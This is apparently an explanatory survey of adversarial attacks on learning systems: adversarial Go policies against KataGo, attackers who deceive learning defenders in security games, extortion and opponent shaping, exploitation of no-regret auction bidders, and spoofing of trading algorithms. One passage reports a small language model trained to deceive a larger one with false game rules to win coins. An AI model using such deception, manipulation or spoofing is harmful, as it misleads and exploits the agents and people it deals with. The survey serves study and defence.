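*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then tries to recapture, but is blocked by Go's superko rule, which forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position. The delay lets the adversary rescue a group that had been dead. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, so it had the information it needed. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

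Wu added examples of the gift attack and the latest circular attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 network, the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, still lost most of its games at both levels of search to another circular attacker, which builds a larger, more oblong ring.

For the repeated rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained their own copy of the June 2022 network. In each round, the victim played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved victim. After nine rounds, the victim could beat every adversary it had trained against, but the next adversary won 59 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

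An attacker from outside this sequence is a harder test, since a real attacker would not have met the intermediate victims. Tseng and colleagues trained one that won 81 percent of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the repeated rounds gave some protection when the victim searched more. They also seem to have made the victim weaker in ordinary play. The original June 2022 network, which had no defence, won 66 percent of its games against the retrained victim when both used 4,096 visits. Retraining had similarly weakened the humanoid runner in You Shall Not Pass.

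Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. That collection might need many variants of the circular attack alone. The rings vary in size, position and contents, and although a human defends against all of them in much the same way, the victims had to learn them more or less separately. Once an adversary wins with one variant, it also has no incentive to find another, so each round of training teaches the victim little about the others.

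### Why the ring confuses the network

Wu suspected that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional architecture, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. He proposed that the network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, without changing which groups were safe or what the best next move was. These edits often dramatically changed both KataGo's evaluation of the position and the activity of a few groups of units in the network's 26th layer. Wu's training on circular positions had altered the same units. This helps locate the error but does not explain it, since those units may only be passing on a mistake made in an earlier layer.

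The vision transformer directly tested Wu's idea, because in a transformer every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other point. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and FAR AI rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took nearly five times as much compute in total as training the transformer, but most of that went into the original adversary, and the further training took less compute than training the transformer.

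The error therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from the narrow experience of self-play, which the humanoid players also had, but mainly because they had ruled out other causes. They did not test a strong Go program trained without self-play, and they accept that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem.

### Average and worst-case strength

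Go ratings assume that the game is transitive, but the adversary's results form a loop, as they did in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats a novice on the research team, but that novice beat the adversary. When the researchers let the public play the adversary on KGS, it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games. It was still predicting KataGo's moves in these games, even though its opponents were human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much. Earlier research had argued that these loops become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

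The loop also helps distinguish manipulation from skill, as the hidden-position test did for the humanoid players. If the adversary had won by playing better Go than KataGo, amateurs could not have beaten it.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for worst-case performance that does not depend on ratings. They call a system human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over and reliably do much better, even at a moment chosen by someone who knows everything about the game. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring or decline to offer the gift.

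Making KataGo stronger on average made it somewhat harder to exploit. But increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, only reduced the original adversary's win rate from 97 to 72 percent. Tseng and colleagues found that even their defended networks gained less from extra search against the strongest adversaries than against copies of themselves with a fixed amount of search.

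Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games for about three years before the attack, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness in that time.

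## Security patrols and attackers who mislead the defender

The humanoid players and KataGo had frozen policies while their adversaries trained against them. A victim that keeps learning is harder to train against because its policy changes, but it learns from behaviour that the adversary controls. Researchers have studied this weakness in security games, which are mathematical models of a defender with too few guards to protect all its targets.

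### Committing to a random schedule

A security game is a type of Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) observes it before responding. The defender leads by committing to a random patrol schedule. The attacker can learn through surveillance how often each target has a guard, but not where the guards will be on a particular day.

Committing first can help the leader even though it reveals information. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a small game. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

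| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays A because it yields more than B whatever the follower does. The follower answers with C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B, the follower prefers D and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between A and B, the follower also prefers D, and the leader averages 3.5.

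The leader does best by playing A two-thirds of the time. C and D then give the follower the same payoff, and the leader averages about 3.67 if the follower chooses D. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the standard solution of these games, the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. The leader could ensure this by playing A very slightly less often, which would make D strictly better for the follower and barely lower the leader's average.

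In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began a trial of software based on this model. The program, ARMOR, randomly chose which roads into the airport would get checkpoints and, from November 2007, which terminals the dog patrols would cover. It gave more weight to targets where an attack would do more damage, and officers could override its schedules. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's algorithm with earlier methods for solving the same kind of game. That comparison measured how well the software computes schedules, not whether the schedules prevented any attacks.

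ARMOR's designers were uncertain about attackers, so they described several types, each with its own payoffs and an assumed probability. Other researchers developed algorithms that let the defender learn the payoffs instead. The defender tries a series of schedules, watches which target the attacker chooses under each, and infers what the attacker values. This works only if the attacker's choices reflect its real payoffs.

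### A false preference between two targets

Suppose one guard has to cover two targets. To the attacker, the first target is worth 4 when unguarded and the second is worth 1, while an attack on a guarded target is worth nothing. If the guard spends a share *c* of the time at the first target and the rest at the second, an attack on the first earns 4(1 − *c*) on average. An attack on the second earns *c* on average, because the second target is unguarded whenever the guard is at the first. The two are equal when *c* is 0.8, and either attack then earns 0.8. Any other split would let the attacker earn more than 0.8 at one of the targets.

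Now suppose the defender has to infer the values, and the attacker always behaves as if the targets were worth 1 and 4. The defender solves 1 − *c* = 4*c* and posts the guard at the first target only 20 percent of the time. That target is really worth 4 to the attacker, so an attack there earns 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 on average, four times what an honest attacker gets.

The attacker has to keep its behaviour consistent with the false values, so it can attack the first target only if an attacker who really held those values might do so. Such an attacker would earn 0.8 from either target, so the tie-breaking assumption decides. The attacker must choose whichever target costs the defender less, which depends on the defender's own losses. If a successful attack costs the defender 1 at the first target and 4 at the second, its expected loss is 0.8 either way, and the attacker is free to pick the first.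 With those losses, different pretences work out as follows:

| Values the attacker acts on | Guard's time at first target | Target attacked | Attacker's real gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 (the truth) | 80% | First | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | First | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | First | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 9 | 10% | Second | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Exaggerating too much backfires. An attacker that pretends to hold values of 1 and 9 draws the guard even further from the first target, but the tie then goes to the second target, where the attacker gains almost nothing. To avoid relying on the defender being exactly indifferent, an attacker can pretend to hold values of 1 and 3.9. The tie then goes to the first target outright, and the attacker earns 3.18.

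The attacker also has to know the defender's losses. If the defender would lose the same amount at either target, pretending to value them at 1 and 4 leads the attacker to the second target and a gain of 0.2, which is less than it would get by being honest. The best lie is then to act as if the targets were equally valuable, which gains the attacker 2.

### How hard the best lie is to compute

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) sets out the general model, in which a follower consistently acts as if it had different payoffs. The follower chooses which type to imitate from a finite list, such as poachers who hunt different animals. It can then easily find the best lie by comparing the results of imitating each type.

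The problem is harder when the attacker may pretend to hold any values at all. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) solved it for security games in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. They proved that the attacker can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into using the maximin strategy, the schedule that minimises the defender's worst-case loss. If that schedule gives every target some protection but none full protection, one of the best lies is to imitate an attacker whose gains are exactly the defender's losses. This makes the game look zero-sum, which is why the pretence of 1 and 4 does best in the table. The defender then gains nothing from learning about the attacker, because it could have computed its maximin schedule without that information.

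Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, also worked out the equilibrium of a security game with a deceptive attacker and gave algorithms for computing it. The defender suffered significant losses in their simulations.

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to every finite two-player Stackelberg game. They proved that the follower can bring about an outcome through false payoffs if and only if the leader gets at least its maximin payoff in that outcome. The leader can secure its maximin payoff whatever the follower does, so the follower cannot deceive it into accepting less. Intuitively, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader more than that by answering every commitment except the desired one with whatever hurts the leader most. The leader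 then has no reason to commit to anything else.

Such a threat could give the follower away, because sometimes no set of payoffs would explain that behaviour. Birmpas and colleagues prove that some other set of false payoffs always produces the same outcome, and that a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. They also show when the follower can avoid depending on ties. Unless two of the leader's actions are equally good best replies to the same follower action, the follower can make the outcome it wants the only equilibrium by giving up an arbitrarily small part of its gain. The pretence of 1 and 3.9 does this in the two-target game.

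The difficulty of the calculation therefore offers defenders little protection. Lying can also multiply the follower's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, as games constructed by Birmpas and colleagues show.

### What the defender can guarantee

An attacker that sticks to its pretence cannot push the defender below its maximin payoff. In the two-target game, the defender's expected loss is therefore at most 0.8, compared with 0.2 against an honest attacker.

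The limit can fail if the attacker drops the pretence. After acting as if the values were 1 and 9, it could attack the first target, which now has a guard only 10 percent of the time. It would earn 3.6, and the defender's expected loss would be 0.9. Gan and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model because the switch would alert the defender. This is reasonable for a poacher who returns every week, but an attacker planning one final, large attack has no reason to care about being found out.

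The defender can also exploit the attacker's need for consistency. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender commit to a policy that assigns a schedule to every set of values it might infer, but not always the schedule that looks best for those values. In the two-target game, a defender that infers values of 1 and 4 could guard the second target 79 percent of the time instead of 80. An attacker who really held those values would now strictly prefer the second target, so the liar has to attack it too, and its real payoff is only 0.21. If the inferred values are genuine, the defender's loss rises only from 0.80 to 0.84.

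That adjustment stops only one lie. The attacker could still pretend to hold values of 1 and 3.9, so a good policy has to account for all possible lies together. For security games with a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a policy. Against each type, the defender keeps some share of what an honest attacker of that type would have left them, and the algorithm makes the smallest of these shares as large as possible. Under this policy, no type gains by imitating another.

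If the list of types is infinite or unknown, the paper proposes a rule of thumb. When several targets tie, the defender randomly picks which one to steer the attacker towards, favouring those where an attack would do it less harm. Against the pretence of 1 and 4, the defender would pick each target half the time, and the attacker's average gain would fall from 3.2 to 1.7, which is still more than twice what it would gain by being honest.

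Outside security games, defending against deception is harder than deceiving. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* shows that finding even an approximately best policy for the leader is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large game. The problem can be solved efficiently if the leader may answer each type with a lottery over strategies and wants a policy that makes honesty the follower's best choice. This policy guarantees the leader at least as much as ignoring the follower's behaviour and playing the best single strategy against the assumed mix of types.

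How much deception matters in practice depends on which attackers the defender considers possible. Gan and colleagues simulated games with 100 randomly generated attacker types, and the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When they added a type whose gains mirrored the defender's losses, the loss became large, because every other type now had an incentive to imitate it. The best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. The second set of results seems more relevant to security, because a defender can rarely rule out an enemy that wants to do as much damage as possible.

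ARMOR was not exposed to this kind of deception, at least as Pita and colleagues describe it, because it took the attackers' payoffs and probabilities as given. Gan and colleagues note that this approach produces a weaker schedule than accurate information about the attacker would.

### Patience and knowledge

The basic models leave out the payoff an attacker loses while the defender is still learning. Suppose the defender tries splitting its patrols evenly in the two-target game. An honest attacker would attack the first target and earn 2, while one pretending to value the targets at 1 and 4 has to attack the second and earns 0.5. Over ten such rounds, the liar earns 15 less. Once the defender settles on the false schedule, the liar earns 2.4 more per round than an honest attacker and makes up the loss in seven rounds. Lying might therefore suit a poacher, but an attacker that expects to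 be caught soon would do better to be honest.

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* examines attackers with a limited number of rounds. They gained significantly from deception when the defender ignored the possibility, but far less when the defender took it into account. In *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, Nguyen and Sinha let the attacker plan misleading attacks over many steps while the defender kept learning, and the attacker again benefited significantly. An attacker therefore doesn't need to play indefinitely to benefit from deception, but it does need enough rounds afterward to exploit it.

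A more serious obstacle is that the attacker has to know the defender's losses at every target, that the defender is learning, and how it will use what it learns. A mistake about the losses can make lying worse than honesty, as it did when the two targets mattered equally to the defender. The two-player models also assume that all the behaviour the defender observes comes from one attacker. In a park with dozens of poachers, one lying poacher would supply only a small part of the data.

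### Cyber defence

Models of network security often use the same structure. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) notes that the defender is usually the leader, on the assumption that the attacker will observe its defences and react to them. A program attacking a network can often probe it many times easily, so patience is probably less of a problem than it is for a poacher. Lack of knowledge may be a bigger problem, since the attacker has to work out what each machine is worth to its owner. Defenders can make this harder with honeypots, decoy machines that look valuable and exist only to attract attackers.

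A defender who uses a honeypot is trying to deceive the attacker, but can also misjudge the attacker. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) proposes a form of deception meant to protect a defender whose model of the attacker may be wrong. It draws on quantal response, a model in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) also has the leader deceive the follower, which learns by trial and error. The leader rewards one action until the follower's estimate of its value is high, then switches to a strategy under which that action is no longer the follower's best choice. The paper proves that this earns the leader more in total than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium would, but only for a certain class of games.

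## Repeated games and auctions: exploiting how an opponent learns

To mislead a patrol, an attacker has to act as if it had different preferences, which lowers its payoff while the defender is learning. An adversary can avoid much of that loss by choosing its behaviour so that any change that improves the learner's results improves the adversary's results more.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

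In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split in the repeated game, until *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) presented a family of strategies that can.

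With one of these strategies, the extortioner's payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. The extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the last column.

| Previous round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | Extortioner's gain minus three times the opponent's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
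| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If s_X is the extortioner's average payoff over a long game and s_Y is the opponent's, then whatever the opponent does,

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

Press and Dyson prove this with matrix determinants and call the family zero-determinant strategies, but there is a shorter argument. To get its probability of cooperating next, the extortioner counts its own last move as 1 for cooperation or 0 for defection, then adds 1/26 of the number in the third column. After mutual cooperation, for example, the probability is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or keep falling, so these adjustments must average zero. The numbers in the third column must then average zero too,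 which gives the equation.

If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the opponent averages about 1.91 to the extortioner's 3.73. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, the averages are 1.52 and 2.56, and if it never cooperates, both get 1. An opponent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own score therefore moves towards cooperating, and each gain it makes gives the extortioner a gain three times as large. Press and Dyson simulated such an opponent against an extortioner with a multiple of 5. In every run the opponent ended up cooperating fully, which left it with 1.59 and the extortioner with 3.94, but they did not prove that this always happens.

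The extortioner doesn't need to know how its opponent learns, or even monitor the learning. A longer memory doesn't help the opponent either, because any strategy that uses it produces the same scores as some strategy that looks back only one round. As the extortioner demands a larger multiple, its best possible payoff approaches 4.33, but the opponent's falls towards 1, leaving the opponent no reason to cooperate.

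An opponent that understands it is being extorted can refuse by always defecting, which lowers its own payoff from 1.91 to 1 and the extortioner's from 3.73 to 1. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might notice and relent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

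Extortion does badly in evolving populations, where copies of a successful strategy meet each other more and more often. If two extortioners each demand three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero, so each gets 1, while two cooperators get 3 each. Extortioners could avoid this by recognising one another, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition. Extortion's weakness against itself matters less to someone who builds a single extortioner to use against many learners, since that extortioner never meets a copy of itself.

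### Shaping the opponent's next lesson

Press and Dyson's extortioner follows a formula for one kind of game, whereas in opponent shaping an agent learns how to influence what its opponent learns. Two ordinary learning agents usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment.

Foerster and co-workers' LOLA (2018), short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, drops that assumption. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction most increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent first predicts the opponent's next learning step,

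Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η is the size of the step. It then changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). The predicted step itself depends on θ₁, so the update includes the effect of the agent's own behaviour on what the opponent is about to learn.

For example, an opponent facing someone who always cooperates can raise its average payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to defection, so it learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the same switch lowers its average from 3 to 1. A LOLA agent can detect that reciprocating makes its opponent more cooperative, and pairs of LOLA agents trained together learned tit-for-tat.

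LOLA needs to know the opponent's learning rule, and it considers only the next step. It also relies on second derivatives, which are noisy to estimate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* adds that the computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need a formula for how the opponent learns. It treats the whole learning process as a larger game in which each move is choosing a policy for an entire episode. After each episode, the opponent learns as it normally would, and an outer program then chooses the next policy. The outer program's reward is the total over many episodes, so it can learn by trial and error to give up some reward early if that changes the opponent in a way that earns it more later.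 This requires many runs of the opponent's learning process.

Both methods maximise the agent's own long-run reward, and whether this leads to cooperation or exploitation depends on the game and the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, LOLA agents learned to cooperate with each other, but M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the same game.

### Selling to a buyer with no regret

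Work on auctions gives a more exact account of which learners an adversary can exploit. A learner's regret after T rounds is

Regret = max_i Σ_t r(i, t) − Σ_t r(i_t, t)

where r(i, t) is what action *i* would have earned in round *t*, and i_t is the action the learner actually chose. It compares the learner's total with that of the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

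An extortioner can gain little from a no-regret learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Whenever the learner cooperates, it would have earned 1 or 2 more by defecting against the same move, so it must defect almost all the time to have no regret. For the same reason, it cannot sustain cooperation with anyone.

In auctions, some no-regret learners are easy to exploit. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies randomly. The buyer bids using a learning algorithm, which is realistic because earlier research found that most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were largely consistent with no-regret learning. Many standard algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3, are mean-based, that is, they almost never choose an action whose total earnings so far are well below those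 of the best action.

Suppose the item is worth either $1 or 50 cents to the buyer, with equal probability. A seller with a fixed price earns at most 50 cents per round on average, either by always selling at 50 cents or by selling half the time at $1. A simplified version of the attack does better against a buyer that always makes the bid with the best record at its current value:

1. For 100 rounds, the seller gives the item away to a buyer who makes the highest bid. From then on, the highest bid costs $1.
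2. When the item is worth 50 cents, the highest bid has a record of $50 at the end of the giveaway. The record then falls by 50 cents per round, so the buyer keeps overpaying for another 100 rounds. Its average price over the 200 rounds is 50 cents, which is all the item was worth.
3. The seller then starts a slightly shorter giveaway for a slightly lower bid that has never won before, and repeats the cycle.
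4. When the item is worth $1, the highest bid has a record of $100, which never falls because the buyer breaks even at a price of $1. The lower bids never catch up, so the buyer goes on paying $1.

Over a long game, the seller's average revenue approaches 75 cents, the item's full average value. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can get arbitrarily close to the full value against any mean-based buyer. The seller can do this with prices fixed before the first round and without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several competing buyers.

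The buyer in the example has no regret, since no single bid would have done better at either value. But when the item was worth $1, the buyer would have gained 50 cents per round by copying the bids it made at the lower value, which won half the items for free. The usual definition of regret leaves out this comparison. Braverman and colleagues describe a modified form of EXP3 against which the seller can earn no more than by charging the best fixed price.

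A simpler precaution is for the buyer never to bid more than the item is worth to it. Against such a buyer, the seller's best scheme in ordinary auction formats is to charge winners their bids and lower the minimum price over time. It works because a buyer that learned to bid high in early rounds is slow to notice that lower bids have started winning. Braverman and colleagues construct cases in which this scheme earns arbitrarily many times as much as the best fixed price, but only a tiny fraction of what the items are worth to the buyer.

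### Stronger learning algorithms

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the question to any repeated two-player game. Under mild assumptions, an adversary that knows the game can average about its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. This value is the most the adversary could get by committing to a strategy in advance. Against a mean-based learner with at least three actions, it can sometimes get more. The following game shows how. Each cell lists the adversary's payoff first.

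| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Adversary plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An adversary that commits to a fixed mix of Up and Down cannot average more than zero. It profits only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. The learner prefers Right to Middle only if the adversary plays Up at least half the time, and then the losses from Up cancel the gains from Down.

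Suppose instead that the adversary plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The learner plays Left for about 550 rounds, because Left earns 50 in the first half and loses it over the next 50 rounds. Middle loses 500 in the first half and takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner plays Right for the last 450 rounds. The adversary averages 0.9 per round.

The learner finishes with a total of zero and has no regret, since no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when the learner played Right. Swap regret measures this mistake. For each action, it compares what the learner earned in the rounds when it chose that action with what the best alternative would have earned in those rounds.

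Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the adversary's long-run average payoff cannot exceed its Stackelberg value. Known methods can efficiently turn any no-regret algorithm into one with this property. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary, because an adversary can do better in some game against any algorithm without it. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the adversary does best in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, so it gains nothing by baiting the learner.

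*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that this protection can take a very long time to become effective. It also requires stronger conditions in games with private information, such as the auction above, and in games with several moves in sequence. The buyer in that auction was exploited even though it had zero swap regret at each of its two values.

A learner can also benefit when an adversary doesn't know its payoffs, because the adversary then has to find its Stackelberg strategy by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find that strategy grows polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against some mean-based learners. So although no-swap-regret learning limits what the adversary can gain, it may also help the adversary reach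 that limit sooner.

### Tests on language-model agents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the approach behind M-FOS to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and chose each move by producing a single token. They played 20-round games in series of five. One player, the ordinary learner, saw only the previous round and updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, also saw how often each outcome had occurred in the series so far, and updated its weights only at the end of the series.

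The prisoner's dilemma used here has a top payoff of 4. In matching pennies, the shaper wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
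|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Extra information alone doesn't explain the effect. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current game, both players still scored 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper also succeeded against opponents that started out with different tendencies to cooperate.

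The victims did worse than extortion can explain. An extorted player still gains by cooperating, but the victim in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 0.10 when it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, a no-regret learner would have averaged about zero in the long run. The researchers cut the victim's learning rate in that game to a tenth of its usual value, less than half of the shaper's, because ordinary learners otherwise settled into predictable play. The lower rate may have made the victim easier to exploit, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in the prisoner's dilemma the victim's learning rate was ten times the shaper's. Larger models or better learning algorithms might resist more, but the researchers tested only this one small model.

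*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* uses a game in which two agents divide coins over many rounds. In each round, both agents draw private rock-paper-scissors hands, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one free-form message and then proposes how many coins it should get. Over many rounds, both do best by reporting their hands honestly and letting the agent with the winning hand take the coins.

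The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed. Because the larger model's weights never changed, this was closer to the attacks on KataGo than to shaping.

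The same study used shaping as a defence. Advantage Alignment, a relative of LOLA that needs less compute, makes an agent more likely to help its opponent when the agent has recently done better than expected, and less likely when it has done worse. When models trained to maximise the two players' joint reward played greedy agents, they got 17.5 per round and the greedy agents got 50.6. When Advantage Alignment agents played greedy agents, they got 26.2 and the greedy agents got 30.0. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 when they played one another. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate with it instead of exploiting it.

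The defence failed in two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy play, and in all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3. The trained agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. An agent needs information about the other player's rewards during training, but not afterwards.

A model with frozen weights can still adapt to an opponent within a single conversation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether an adversary could exploit this adaptation, using small recurrent networks in place of language models. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a game lasts 100 rounds. They first trained an agent against randomly generated opponents until it could work out an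 opponent's habits and find a best response within one game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it.

The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Its average payoff was about 0.9 or 1.25 per round, depending on the training method, and the higher figure is above the payoff for mutual cooperation. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative, although with one of the methods some pairs later fell back into defection. Agents trained against a mixture of random opponents and other learners also learned to cooperate, but they defected if the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing, since they then had no need to adapt during the game.

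Training against varied opponents made victims harder to exploit in Laser Tag, but in these experiments it taught the victim to adapt to each opponent, and the extortioner exploited that ability.

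## False orders aimed at trading algorithms

In a financial market, a trader can mislead many algorithms at once by spoofing, which means posting orders it intends to cancel. Spoofing works because many algorithms predict the next price from the orders that other traders have posted.

### The order book and its imbalance

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a set quantity at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the limit order book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. The best bid is the highest price any buyer in the book is offering, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller is asking. Everyone can see the orders, but the public data does not show who placed them.

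When buyers want much more than sellers are offering, the price is more likely to rise. A common measure of this pressure is the imbalance

I = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the volume at the best bid and V_a the volume at the best ask. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, note that an abundant literature uses it to predict the next trade or price move.

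Suppose there are 100 units on each side of the order book, so the imbalance is 0. A spoofer with stock to sell posts a false bid for 400 units, which raises the imbalance to (500 − 100) / 600, or 0.67. An algorithm that uses the imbalance predicts that the price will rise and buys. The spoofer sells to it and cancels the bid. The imbalance drops back, and the algorithm is left holding stock it bought in response to false demand.

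A spoofer's bid is a real order that anyone can accept while it is in the order book. Only the spoofer's intention is false, and US law defines the offence by it. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) note that under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, spoofing means making a bid or offer while planning to cancel it before it trades. They also describe a variant called layering, in which the trader puts many orders on one side of the book.

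### When a false order pays

The spoofer's main risk is that someone accepts the false order. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the trade-off with a trader who wants two shares when sellers are offering one at 10 and another at 11. Buying both now costs 21. If the trader waits, all prices rise or fall by 1, and the two shares cost 23 or 19.

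The trader can also post a false offer to sell one share just above the best ask while waiting. The offer makes the market look weaker and lowers the probability of a rise to *p*. But with probability *q* someone accepts it, and the trader has to buy that share back for 1 more than it received. The average cost is then

19 + 4p + q

If the false offer lowers the probability of a rise from 50 to 30 percent, spoofing costs 20.2 + *q*. It is then cheaper than buying immediately unless the chance of execution is above 80 percent.

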